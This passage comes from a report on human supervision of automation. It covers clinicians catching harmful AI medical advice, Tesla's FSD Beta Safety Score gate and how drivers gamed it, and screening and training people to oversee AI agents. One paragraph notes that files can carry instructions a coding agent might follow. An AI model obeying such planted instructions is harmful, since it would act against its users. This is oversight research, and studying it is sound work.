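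Patients' health didn't measurably improve. In the later trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Unlike the earlier study, the trial also included no special efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

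The fall in errors is a good reason to use AI Consult, but it is little evidence of whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. At Penda the clinician makes a plan and the software checks it for problems, so most of the errors the software prevented were the clinician's own. If the software is right often enough, a clinician using it can do better than one working alone without ever noticing when it is wrong. As with Tesla's collision rates, the combined result doesn't show how much the clinician and the software each contributed. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies, which found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone.

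The colours also provide some evidence on a feature that many products might copy, a cue that tells users which cases need attention. Korom and colleagues compared the software's final colour for each visit with the errors that physicians found:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

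The cue is informative, since errors were about twice as common after red as after green. But the reviewers judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. A clinician who stopped checking after a green tick would miss all of these, and could do worse than with no cue. Red can mislead too, because nearly a third of the treatments left in red had no significant error, so some of the clinicians who overrode those alerts were right.

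Penda's safety reports include examples of the software missing a problem. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. Clinicians can catch an omission like this only by noticing the problem themselves, because there is no bad recommendation to reject.

### Catching harmful advice in live care

Most of the catch rates so far come from written cases or stored images, where researchers know the right answer because they planted the errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed text or structured tasks rather than a consultation that unfolds as the physician asks questions.

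It isn't clear whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors in practice than in these studies. They might catch more because mistakes could hurt someone and, unlike participants reading written cases, they can go back and examine the patient, who might mention something that contradicts the software. But clinicians also have other patients waiting, and errors might be easier to miss when they are rare. Experimenters made 30–50% of the advice wrong in the studies of mammograms and AI-trained physicians, far more than in a good product.

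Some evidence from live use suggests that physicians don't simply copy what the software produces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The result would be the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, so it can't show that they were checking it.

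The most direct estimate comes from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, the panel could see the clinician's notes from before the advice, the advice and the final record.

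The panel identified harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), 37 of which raised a major safety concern. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Taken at face value, this is a catch rate of 42%, with a confidence interval from 33% to 51%. At follow-up, none of the patients had come to harm as a result.

Local staff could easily spot some of the software's errors. It read the abbreviation FGC as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. Inappropriate medication was more common among the harmful recommendations, and probably harder to recognise.

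The 42% of harmful recommendations that clinicians didn't follow can't all be credited to their judgement, because they often ignored good advice too. They changed nothing in response to the software in 62% of all visits, and they followed only 22% of the beneficial recommendations, compared with 58% of the harmful ones. On those figures, they did worse than chance at telling the two apart, since choosing at random would have led them to follow both equally often.

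That conclusion is probably too harsh. When the authors re-examined the 37 major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had raised 10 of them. Most involved omissions by the software, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then kept to the original plan would count as having followed harmful advice, even though the software had only failed to correct the clinician's own mistake. Following beneficial advice, by contrast, usually meant changing something. The comparison therefore overstates how drawn clinicians were to bad advice, but it gives no evidence that they were good at filtering it out.

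Penda's studies and the trial of AI-trained physicians all used GPT-4o. Much stronger models are now available, and they should give bad advice less often. It is unclear whether clinicians would catch a larger or smaller share of the bad advice that remains. The research on rare targets suggests a smaller share, and a stronger model's errors are likely to be less obvious than a misread abbreviation.

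Other makers of decision support could estimate the catch rate for their own tools as Agweyu and colleagues did, without planting false recommendations in real patients' records, as long as they store the clinician's notes from before and after the advice. But the method depends on harmful advice being fairly common. Penda's panel read 1,469 records and found 115 harmful recommendations, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about nine percentage points. If a better model gave harmful advice in one visit in a thousand, reading the same number of records would find one or two cases.

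## Screening applicants by their behaviour

A company that needs its users to catch more failures can try to admit better users. Behavioural screening admits or refuses applicants based on their recorded behaviour, rather than on what they say or pay. In the best-known attempt, from October 2021 to November 2022, Tesla required owners who had paid for Full Self-Driving to also earn a qualifying driving score before they could try FSD Beta.

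### How Tesla scored its applicants

Tesla launched its FSD Beta in October 2020 with a few hundred employees and a smaller number of outsiders, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD Beta now available to anyone in North America*. A year later it had about 2,000 testers. On the weekend of 25 September 2021, Tesla let other owners join the queue by requesting access on the car's screen. The Tesla app then showed them a Safety Score from 0 to 100.

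Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* explains the calculation. It starts from five factors:

- *w*, the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres
- *b*, hard braking: the percentage of braking time in which the car loses more than 6.7 mph in a second
- *t*, aggressive turning: a similar percentage for sideways acceleration
- *f*, unsafe following: how often the driver is less than a second from the car in front, as a percentage of the time spent within three seconds of it, at 50 mph or more
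- *d*, forced disengagement: 1 if Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of a trip because the driver had ignored three warnings, and 0 otherwise

With the coefficients rounded, the formula for a day's driving is

*predicted collisions per million miles = 0.683 × 1.023ʷ × 1.127ᵇ × 1.020ᵗ × 1.001ᶠ × 1.318ᵈ*

*score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions*

| A day's driving | Predicted collisions per million miles | Score |
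|---|---|---|
| None of the five factors recorded | 0.68 | 100 |
| One forced disengagement, otherwise clean | 0.90 | 95.1 |
| 5% of braking is hard, otherwise clean | 1.24 | 87.4 |

Forced disengagement is the only factor that concerns supervision, and it has little effect on the score. Ignoring three warnings to pay attention would lose a driver only as many points as braking hard 2.3% of the time. The app also averaged up to 30 days of scores, weighted by distance, so one forced disengagement in a month of otherwise perfect and equally long days would leave the average at 99.8.

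Apart from forced disengagements, the formula ignored driving while Autopilot was on and for three seconds after it was switched off. This fairly avoided blaming owners for how the car drove, but it also excluded drivers' behaviour as they took over from the car, which is what a screen for supervisors most needs to measure.

Tesla had fitted the Safety Score formula to six billion miles of driving to predict collisions, which is a different purpose from screening applicants. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher, pointed out that the formula's factors were ones insurers use, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*.

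### How the bar came down

| Date | Score needed |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2021 | 100, over at least 100 miles |
| 24 October 2021 | 99 |
| Late November 2021 (planned) | 98 |
| June 2022 | about 95, with reports of 93 and 91 |
| September 2022 | 80, over at least 100 miles |
| 24 November 2022 | none |

At the start, Elon Musk said that only about 1,000 drivers had a perfect safety score over 100 miles, according to Carscoops. Not Tesla App's *98 Safety Scorers to get Tesla FSD Beta 10.5 instead* gives the dates for the next two steps. By June 2022, Musk spoke of 100,000 cars (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement*). The September change brought the total to about 160,000 testers (Mihalascu, 2022, *Tesla's FSD Beta Expands To 60,000 More Owners*). On Thanksgiving, Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought the Full Self-Driving option could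 have the beta (Reuters, 2022, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America*).

Tesla expected most drivers to score 80 or above, so even before it removed the score requirement, the September threshold could exclude only a minority. In the earlier, stricter period, a good score did not guarantee access. NHTSA owned a Tesla with the FSD option, drove it more than 700 miles and scored 99, but in January 2022 it had to email the company to ask why it still had no access. InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* reports that Musk agreed to switch it on that August, after the email appeared on Twitter.

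Drive Tesla Canada attributes the falling threshold to the software maturing. Tesla also wanted a million testers by the end of 2022, and a strict screen would have made that impossible. Better software only partly justifies relaxing a screen, because users may catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. Evidence that testers with lower scores supervised just as well would have been a better reason. Tesla knew each tester's score and could have compared it with later forced disengagements, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

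### How applicants gamed the score

Because Tesla had published the scoring formula, applicants knew what to avoid. In the first week, Vice reported that one driver was raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who ran a red light and by circling the block a few times before going home. Others discussed coasting at stop signs and speeding up through yellow lights. *Tesla Rolls Out "FSD Beta Button" & "Safety Score"* (CleanTechnica, 2021) recounts braking hard for a changing light, which was the safer choice, and apparently losing points for it.

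A driver doing 45 mph needs nearly 70 metres to stop without exceeding the braking rule's limit, but the driver in the earlier red-light example had only 40. An owner who spent weeks learning never to brake hard was therefore practising the opposite of what the job sometimes requires.

Other applicants manipulated their scores without driving more safely. Vice's *Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla's Safety Score* describes owners who held down two buttons on the steering wheel to restart the car's computer before a trip ended, which seemed to erase the trip's data. One YouTuber who had braked hard once offset it by circling his neighbourhood, speeding away from stop signs and then braking as gently and for as long as he could, because the formula used the share of braking that was hard. Owners could also reset their score by leaving the queue and rejoining it, though the 100-mile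 minimum would have limited what they gained.

The score also did not penalise some bad driving. InsideEVs described a filmed test in which the driver sped, ignored red lights and did not signal, but lost points only for braking, turning and following distance.

Nobody knows how many of the first 1,000 admitted owners had cheated. A cut-off of exactly 100 was probably the worst choice for preventing it. Even careful drivers brake hard now and then, so requiring a perfect score favours people with easy routes, people who will drive strangely for a fortnight, and people who edit the record. A threshold of 95 over several months would have been harder to exploit and easier for a good driver to meet. Vice noted that the insurer Progressive tracks drivers for at least six months, compared with Tesla's 30 days.

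Later versions of the score fixed some of these problems. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the company stopped penalising hard braking when the car detected a yellow light, and added factors for speeding, late-night driving and unfastened seatbelts. By then the score no longer controlled access to FSD.

### Why the current score can't screen supervisors

The Safety Score survives as a way to set premiums for Tesla's own car insurance. Version 3.0, which Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that Tesla launched in April 2026 for new policies in six states, gives a score of 100 to every mile driven with FSD on. The formula in Tesla's *Safety Score* is

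*combined score = share of miles on FSD × 100 + share of miles driven manually × manual score*

A poor driver with a manual score of 70 who uses FSD for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. That would have been close to the bar for FSD Beta in June 2022.

A forced disengagement now lowers the score for an otherwise clean day by 3.4 points, down from 7.2 in version 2.2. The formula applies that penalty only to the manual part, so people who rely more on the system lose fewer points for ignoring its warnings. At 80% FSD use, the loss is 0.7 points.

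This may be a reasonable way to price insurance. If Tesla believes that cars on FSD crash less often, it should charge less for those miles, whether the driver or the software prevents the crashes. But the score is poor evidence that a customer supervises well, because a driver asleep at the wheel would score 100 for every mile, less a small deduction if the car detected it.

### Do careful drivers make good supervisors?

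The case for Tesla's gate assumes that people who drive carefully also supervise carefully. Two studies offer some support for this. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, found that people keep their manual driving style when they take control back from an automated car. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* found that drivers at high risk of crashing perceived hazards less well during takeovers than lower-risk drivers did.

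*Highly automated driving* tested 118 people in a simulator and found that annual mileage was the only measure of experience that predicted whether they took over successfully in a critical situation; age and years since getting a licence did not. Tesla's score gave no credit for mileage, because it averaged over however many miles an owner drove.

This research mostly concerns what drivers do once they are taking over. A supervisor first has to decide that a takeover is necessary, and people differ a great deal in when they decide this. *Drivers' driving style and their take-over-control judgment* tested ten people in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and varied how sharply that car slowed down. Some participants stepped in when there was little danger, while others did nothing even when they got very close to the car ahead, and a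 smooth, patient driver could belong to either group.

The score may even have selected the wrong people. Michael Barnard argued in CleanTechnica's *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* that it filtered out impatient drivers, who would have switched off a car that hesitated at every junction. He was speculating about Tesla's motives, but the effect is plausible. A person who tolerates odd behaviour from the car may also wait longer before intervening, and in the Volvo experiments the only drivers who crashed had reported high trust in the automation.

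Barnard also suspected that Tesla wanted drivers with easy daily routes. If so, the screening could have prevented harm without improving anyone's supervision, because a car on quiet roads makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Tesla would then have lost that benefit when it opened the beta to everyone.

### Predicting crashes from behaviour under automation

The alternative is to watch people supervise. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied 54 of the drivers from the Volvo track experiments and found three signs that a driver would later hit the obstacle, all visible during the preceding half hour of near-perfect automation.

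Drivers who crashed tended to pay little visual attention to the road ahead and were slow to look back at it when the car reminded them to. A high share of gaze on the centre of the road was also a warning sign. This can fit with the other two signs, because a driver who stares at one spot isn't looking around for hazards, and fixed staring can accompany a wandering mind. An algorithm that combined measures of all three behaviours separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't with what the researchers call very high performance.

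How much this would help depends on the algorithm's hit rate and false-alarm rate among new drivers. Suppose it flagged 90% of future crashers and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. Of the 76 Volvo drivers, 21 crashed. The algorithm would have turned away 19 of them, along with five or six drivers who did not crash. Of the roughly 52 who remained, two would have crashed. The catch rate would have risen from 72% to 96%, which no plausible version of the Safety Score could achieve.

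The algorithm would probably perform worse in real use. With only 54 drivers, it can easily pick up quirks of the people it was built on, so it needs to be tested on others. The behaviour also came from the same drive as the crash, so it may reflect a lapse in attention that afternoon rather than poor supervision in general. Tivesten and colleagues proposed that the car reduce or switch off assistance in real time when the pattern appeared. For screening, a company would have to show that someone's pattern in one week predicts their catch rate in later weeks.

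### How much selection can add

A standard formula from personnel selection gives the improvement a company can expect:

*gain in catch rate = validity × mean standard score of those admitted × spread*

Validity, or predictive validity, is the correlation between the screening score and later performance, here the catch rate. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The mean standard score is how far above average the admitted applicants scored, in standard deviations. It depends on how choosy the company is, and for the top 10% of a normal distribution it is about 1.75. Spread is the standard deviation of catch rates among applicants. If it is 15 percentage points, the gains are:

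| Share admitted | Gain with validity 0.2 | Gain with validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 8 points | 20 points |
| Top 10% | 5 points | 13 points |
| Top 50% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Top 80% | 1 point | 3 points |

Starting from the Volvo drivers' 72%, a company that admitted only the top 10% of applicants would reach 77% with the weaker test and 85% with the stronger one. To reach 90%, it would need a test with a validity of nearly 0.7. The Safety Score's validity for predicting how well people supervise is unknown, but 0.2 seems a generous guess, given that drivers gamed the score. By the time Tesla was admitting everyone who scored 80 or above, even a good test would have made little difference.

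The spread in catch rates between users matters just as much, and companies rarely know it. Among Anthropic's testers, it could be anywhere from zero, if all of them are equally good, to 34 points, if some catch every dangerous command and the rest catch none. At 34 points, a test with validity 0.5 would raise the catch rate of the top 10% by about 30 points. A sensible first step before designing a screen would be to give each of a few hundred testers several dangerous commands, to see which extreme is closer to the truth.

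### A selection test that worked

Airport security is a better precedent than driving. The psychologists Diana Hardmeier, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger developed the X-ray Object Recognition Test for people applying to screen baggage. Applicants look briefly at X-ray images of bags and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. The images vary in how far the weapon is rotated, how much other objects cover it and how cluttered the bag is. Novices already know what guns and knives look like, so the test measures how well they cope with these variations and depends less on what they have learned about bombs.

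In 2006 the three researchers reported that screeners hired with the help of the test later detected more than screeners hired without it. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but Tesla's gate never had evidence of this kind. The evidence was possible because the test is a small sample of the job and airports keep measuring screeners after hiring them, so they can check whether high scorers become good screeners.

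A laboratory study suggests how valid such tests could be. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* measured 141 people's visual memory, vigilance, attentional control, personality and ability to find common targets. Together these predicted more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets, a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation would probably be lower in a new group, and searching for shapes on a screen is closer to baggage screening than to judging a shell command. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent might be a short test of reading commands in context.

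### Gates on AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents have mostly limited access by criteria unrelated to how well people supervise, most often price. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to US subscribers paying $200 a month. By July it was offering a successor to people paying $20. A high price improves safety by limiting the number of users while the company looks for problems. But it selects heavy users who value their time, and among Claude Code users, the most experienced were the most likely to let the agent run without manual approval.

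Waiting lists select for eager users. When Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that acts inside the Chrome browser in August 2025, it started with 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan and invited others to join a waiting list. By the end of the year, it had opened the product to all paying subscribers. Someone who signs up on the first day may be unusually well informed about the risks or unusually keen to hand over the work, and a developer can't tell which from the list.

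Identity checks make deliberate misuse riskier for the user, but they don't prevent an honest user from approving a bad command. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In 2026, it added identity checks for people doing security work.

An employer's administrator has the best chance of choosing users well. In Claude Code, administrators can stop staff from switching off permission checks. They can also find out which developers are good programmers, and in the hidden-fault experiment programming skill was a better guide than experience with agents. But administrators may not use what they know. An employer who bought the agent to save time has reasons to be generous with permissions, and a self-employed developer has no administrator.

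These products can screen users by their behaviour without extra equipment. The vendor of a coding agent could record how long a user looks at a prompt, whether they open the script it refers to, and whether they ever refuse anything. These measures are easy to collect, but they could make a fast reader look careless or a distracted one look thorough, so the vendor should first test whether they predict which users catch deliberately planted failures.

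### Fairness, privacy and enthusiasts

Tesla charged for the product before deciding who could use it. By November 2022 the option cost $15,000, according to InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*, and some owners had been waiting for years. Fortune (2021) reported that Musk was considering a cut-off for owners who had paid but scored below 60. Excluding a dangerous supervisor who has paid is defensible because other road users never agreed to the risk, but keeping their money is much harder to defend. A company should tell customers about the screen before they buy and refund anyone who fails it.

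A screen can also penalise people for where they live and when they drive. City drivers meet more yellow lights and cyclists. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* describes owners who chose routes with fewer traffic lights, which not everyone can do. The late-night factor, added later, lowers the score of a nurse who drives home at 2 a.m. That factor may well predict crashes, but it doesn't follow that it measures how the nurse supervises. If a screen turns away more people from one group, the company should be able to show that the screen predicts catch rates within that group.

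A more basic defect of Tesla's score was that it was assigned to the vehicle rather than the driver. If two people shared a car, the score combined their driving, and a passing score unlocked the feature for anyone who drove it. The same problem arises when colleagues share a software login.

Better screens raise stronger privacy objections. The Safety Score recorded how people braked, turned and followed other cars, and later when they drove at night. The eye tracking that Tivesten and colleagues used is more intrusive, and a record of a developer's approvals could expose an employer's code. Applicants may accept this for a trial, but companies tend to find other uses for the data. Musk promised that drivers with perfect scores would get steep insurance discounts as well as FSD Beta. A company could avoid much of the problem by deleting everything except the test results after the decision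 and promising not to use any of the data for pricing.

Applicants have a fair claim to know how a company judges them, but Tesla's openness about this helped its applicants cheat. This is less of a problem when the test is a sample of the job. If a company tells applicants that it will insert fake failures and count both the failures they catch and their false alarms, the only good way to prepare is to supervise carefully.

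Any voluntary programme also attracts enthusiasts. Covering Companies (2021) described Tesla's early testers as employees and "superfans". Fortune (2022) reported that some testers posted proudly when they received a new version before others, and said the scores made the experience a game. Enthusiasts are valuable because they learn a product's quirks and report them. But they may also forgive its mistakes, and those who enjoy the status of early access have a reason not to complain. AVSC's preference for sceptical test drivers therefore makes sense when selecting customers too.

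Enthusiasm also distorts the evidence for a wider release. A company can learn little about what the next 100,000 customers will do from a good record among 1,000 perfect scorers. Before lowering a threshold, the company could admit a small random sample of applicants who scored below it and measure their catch rate separately.

*Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, a 2021 newsletter article, called it a good idea to limit risky features to the safest drivers, provided that the score was well designed, and added that doing so gives every driver a reason to drive better. But it also called it reckless to recruit customers as testers of unproven technology at all.

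### Screening by supervised trial use

The evidence points towards a trial in which applicants do the actual job while a safeguard protects them from their mistakes. A coding agent can work on a copy of the user's project in a sandbox. Clinicians can review advice on past cases. In a car, a professional with a second brake pedal can sit beside the applicant, though the cost would limit this to small programmes. Applicants would have to face dangerous failures in a simulator.

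The trial should last at least a month, with most of the seeded failures in the later part, because people often supervise less carefully after the first few weeks. The company records which failures each applicant catches in time and how often they stop something harmless, and it sets the pass marks for both before the trial starts. It ties the result to the person, not to an account or a car.

Testing each applicant on just ten seeded failures would help. If applicants' true catch rates average 72% with a spread of 15 points, as in the earlier example, and the seeded failures are as hard to catch as real ones, about 12% of applicants would catch all ten. Their true catch rate would average about 88%. With 20 seeded failures, only 4% would catch them all, and their true catch rate would average 92%. This standard is much looser than proving that each person catches more than 90% of failures,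 but it is enough for a company that cares about total misses.

The company also has to find out whether its screen works. If it admits only people who passed, it will never learn how the others would have done. It should let a few randomly chosen applicants who failed continue in the protected setting, and compare their later catch rates with those of people who passed. If there is no difference, it should drop the screen. Applicants who fail should be able to train and try again with different seeds. Admission can't be permanent, because people who pass may still get worse.

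This kind of screen suits a small programme much better than a mass product. Filling 1,000 places requires testing about 8,300 applicants with ten seeds each, or 24,000 with twenty. A company that wants a million users to supervise at 92% would have to test 24 million people.

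## Training users to supervise

A company that can't afford to turn away most of its customers can try to train them to supervise agents better. Most customers currently get very little training.

### What customers get now

In the Netherlands, Tesla owners must complete an in-car tutorial and pass a quiz before they can use FSD Supervised for the first time. The tutorial explains the controls and how to tell when the system is active. According to Stumpf in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*, the quiz has two questions. One asks the driver to pick the image in which FSD is active, and the other asks whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is on.

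The image question tests whether the driver can read the display. This is useful because a driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering won't steer. The question about responsibility tests whether the driver knows the rule, though most people could guess the answer. Neither question covers the situations the system handles badly, what a failure looks like from the driver's seat, or how little time the driver may have to stop it, so the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle would probably have passed.

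The tutorial helps Tesla comply with UN Regulation 171, which sets international rules for this kind of driver assistance. According to Stumpf, manufacturers must educate drivers about the system's performance to avoid "misinterpretation, overestimation, or difficulty". Yet a driver who greatly overestimates the car could answer both questions correctly. The Dutch regulator, RDW, seems to rely more on driver monitoring, and its public explanation of the approval doesn't mention the quiz.

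Coding agents usually come with even less training. In 2025, Claude Code opened with a short notice that Claude can make mistakes and that users should review its work, then asked whether the user trusted the files in the current folder. The question matters because a stranger's file can contain instructions that the agent might follow. But users could get past both screens by pressing Enter, and neither tested whether they would recognise a dangerous command.

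Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial automation and learn mainly by trial and error, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*. Trial and error may not teach them enough. AAA's *New Vehicle Technology* (2022), which covers owners' first six months with adaptive cruise control, concludes that it gets a driver "only so far".

Training can aim to teach users what the system can't do, make them expect failures, or give them practice at intervening. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A developer may know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, but not expect it to happen today or recognise the command when it appears.

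### Knowing the limits

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) report two experiments in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Participants answered questions about driver assistance before and after training, then drove a simulator in situations that the assistance could not handle reliably. The researchers conclude that training improved understanding, but that its relationship to safe driving on real roads needs more research.

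Knowing a system's limits may not be enough to supervise it well. In *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Roberts and Ebadi (2020) had one group read the parts of a real owner's manual that described the driving system's limits. Participants knew they would be tested on the material, so they had good reason to read carefully. In a simulator immediately afterwards, they took over successfully in 27% of the situations that required it, compared with 23.7% for a group that had studied unrelated features, such as parking sensors. With only 36 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the group that read about the limits still failed nearly three quarters of the time.

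How a briefing describes the system may matter a little. In an experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 55 drivers who had never used partial automation each received one of three briefings lasting about five minutes. The basic version said that the car could drive itself, but the driver had to monitor the road and take over when alerted. A capability-focused version explained how the cameras detect other vehicles and why bad weather makes them less accurate. A limitation-focused version concentrated on the conditions in which the system might reach its limits. The drivers then supervised a simulated car on a motorway for 15 minutes, until the vehicle in front braked too hard for the automation to cope.

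Drivers took over in a median of 2.1 seconds after the capability-focused briefing, 2.8 seconds after the limitation-focused briefing and 2.7 seconds after the basic one. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the time separating the fastest and slowest groups. Only the difference between the capability-focused and limitation-focused groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either briefing was better than telling drivers almost nothing.

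Trust in the system rose in every group, by about 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the type of briefing made no detectable difference. A few minutes of reliable driving therefore seems to affect trust more than a short briefing does. People whose trust rose more also tended to report more mind wandering, though the relationship was weak.

The experiment also tested only part of the supervisor's job. Drivers didn't have to notice the failure themselves, because the car sounded an alarm and displayed a warning when they had to take over. The session took 80 minutes, including the briefing, so the experiment didn't test whether any benefit would last until the next day.

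### Expecting failure

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested whether drivers respond better to a failure if they expect to have to intervene. The researchers, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, told some of their 96 participants that they would "likely need to intervene" while the steering assistance was on, and the rest that they might have to "in rare circumstances". They also varied how well the car steered, so some participants had accurate expectations and others did not.

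The participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, then moved to a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. On their seventh run, the car either drifted across the lane marking or came up behind a much slower vehicle when the car between them swerved away. Participants received no alert. Those who expected to intervene frequently did not respond detectably faster than the others. Thirteen people had still not reacted after six seconds, when an experimenter stepped in.

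This result is weaker evidence against training than it may seem. The two versions of the training differed in what they said about steering, but for half of the participants the surprise was a slow vehicle ahead. Some of them deliberately waited to see what the car would do, and its cruise control could slow down for the vehicle, so a late response was not always a lapse in supervision.

Expectations did affect how people behaved before the surprise. On public roads, participants who expected to intervene only rarely had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of a sampled period, regardless of how well the car steered. The confidence interval ran from no difference to a ninefold difference in odds. A company that oversells its product can therefore make supervision worse, so an accurate description is worth giving even if it doesn't speed up anyone's reactions.

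The surprise changed behaviour in every group. Afterwards, participants' odds of driving mostly hands-free fell by about half, and they spent 8 percentage points less time looking away from the road while a video was playing. This happened even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. Their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the change.

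Trainers can use this effect by letting users experience failures while it is safe. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the assistant also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected.

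The students then worked for 100 minutes. The assistant handled the first nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. The two groups did about equally well when the assistant missed another fault later in the session, by which time the warned group had also experienced a failure.

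The protection applied only to the kind of failure the students had experienced. At the end of the session, 74% of students accepted a wrong diagnosis from the assistant, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the Berlin researchers found the reverse pattern. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look harder for faults when the assistant reported none. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend exposing trainees to failures of every automated function. A developer who has practised catching bad deletions may need separate practice at catching leaks of private data.

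A larger experiment found a similar benefit for wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students supervise the same kind of system, and half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When another came at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Nearly all of this difference came from students who worked for only half an hour before the final wrong diagnosis. Among those who worked for two hours, two of the 22 who had seen an early failure accepted it, compared with three of the other 22. Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure still checked slightly more, opening 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others.

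Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the error. Most of the five seem not to have fully taken in what they saw. The same may happen when a coding agent makes users open a script before approving it.

It is even less clear whether any benefit lasts for days. In another process-control experiment, researchers tested people for three hours, a week after training them. Those who had trained with an assistant that missed faults were very likely to accept wrong diagnoses. The differences in trust that training had created also disappeared during the test.

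*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes, however, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The trial in which physicians followed planted errors despite 20 hours of AI training supports this conclusion. But training can still reduce a problem without preventing it entirely. Cutting the share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, as in the larger experiment, would be a big improvement if it lasted and carried over to real work.

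### Practising the intervention

The best results for drivers come from a third group in Roberts and Ebadi's experiment, who trained by making mistakes, getting feedback and trying again, stages the researchers call mistakes, mentoring and mastery. Participants watched 14 traffic situations on a computer, each made up of seven still images shown for two seconds apiece, and clicked a button when they thought they should take over. Half of the situations didn't require them to take over.

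A participant who failed to take over when necessary saw an explanation and tried again. Those who did take over had to say why, and the program corrected them if their reason was wrong. They then practised in a more complex situation. In the simulator afterwards, this group took over successfully in 91.7% of the situations that required it, more than three times the rate of the group that had read the manual. Participants apparently made no needless takeovers.

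A company should not expect a 92% catch rate from its customers on this evidence. The simulator test immediately followed the training and used the same types of situation, such as roadworks, cyclists and oversized trucks. Seven of the ten test situations required a takeover, so participants had no long, uneventful drive in which to lose concentration. The other three contained no hazards, which made false alarms easy to avoid.

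The participants may also have learned to take over in certain places instead of learning to spot failures. That is sensible with a system that can't handle roadworks or junctions. But a product like FSD handles most junctions correctly, and a driver who took over at every one would get little use from it. The driver instead has to recognize the one junction among hundreds where the system is about to fail, and learning to do that would require training with many more pairs of nearly identical situations.

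Drivers also need physical practice, because they may have only a second or two to brake or steer. AVSC's test drivers practise on a closed course, but few customers have access to one. Lessons during ordinary driving are possible but need care. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes a study of whether drivers would use such training. The researchers started lessons only at places they considered safe, such as straight stretches with no merging traffic, and did not test whether the training worked.

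Developers can refuse a command with one keystroke, so they should spend most of their practice judging commands. They should still rehearse stopping a running agent, using a control that works even if the agent ignores their messages.

### A training plan for a coding agent

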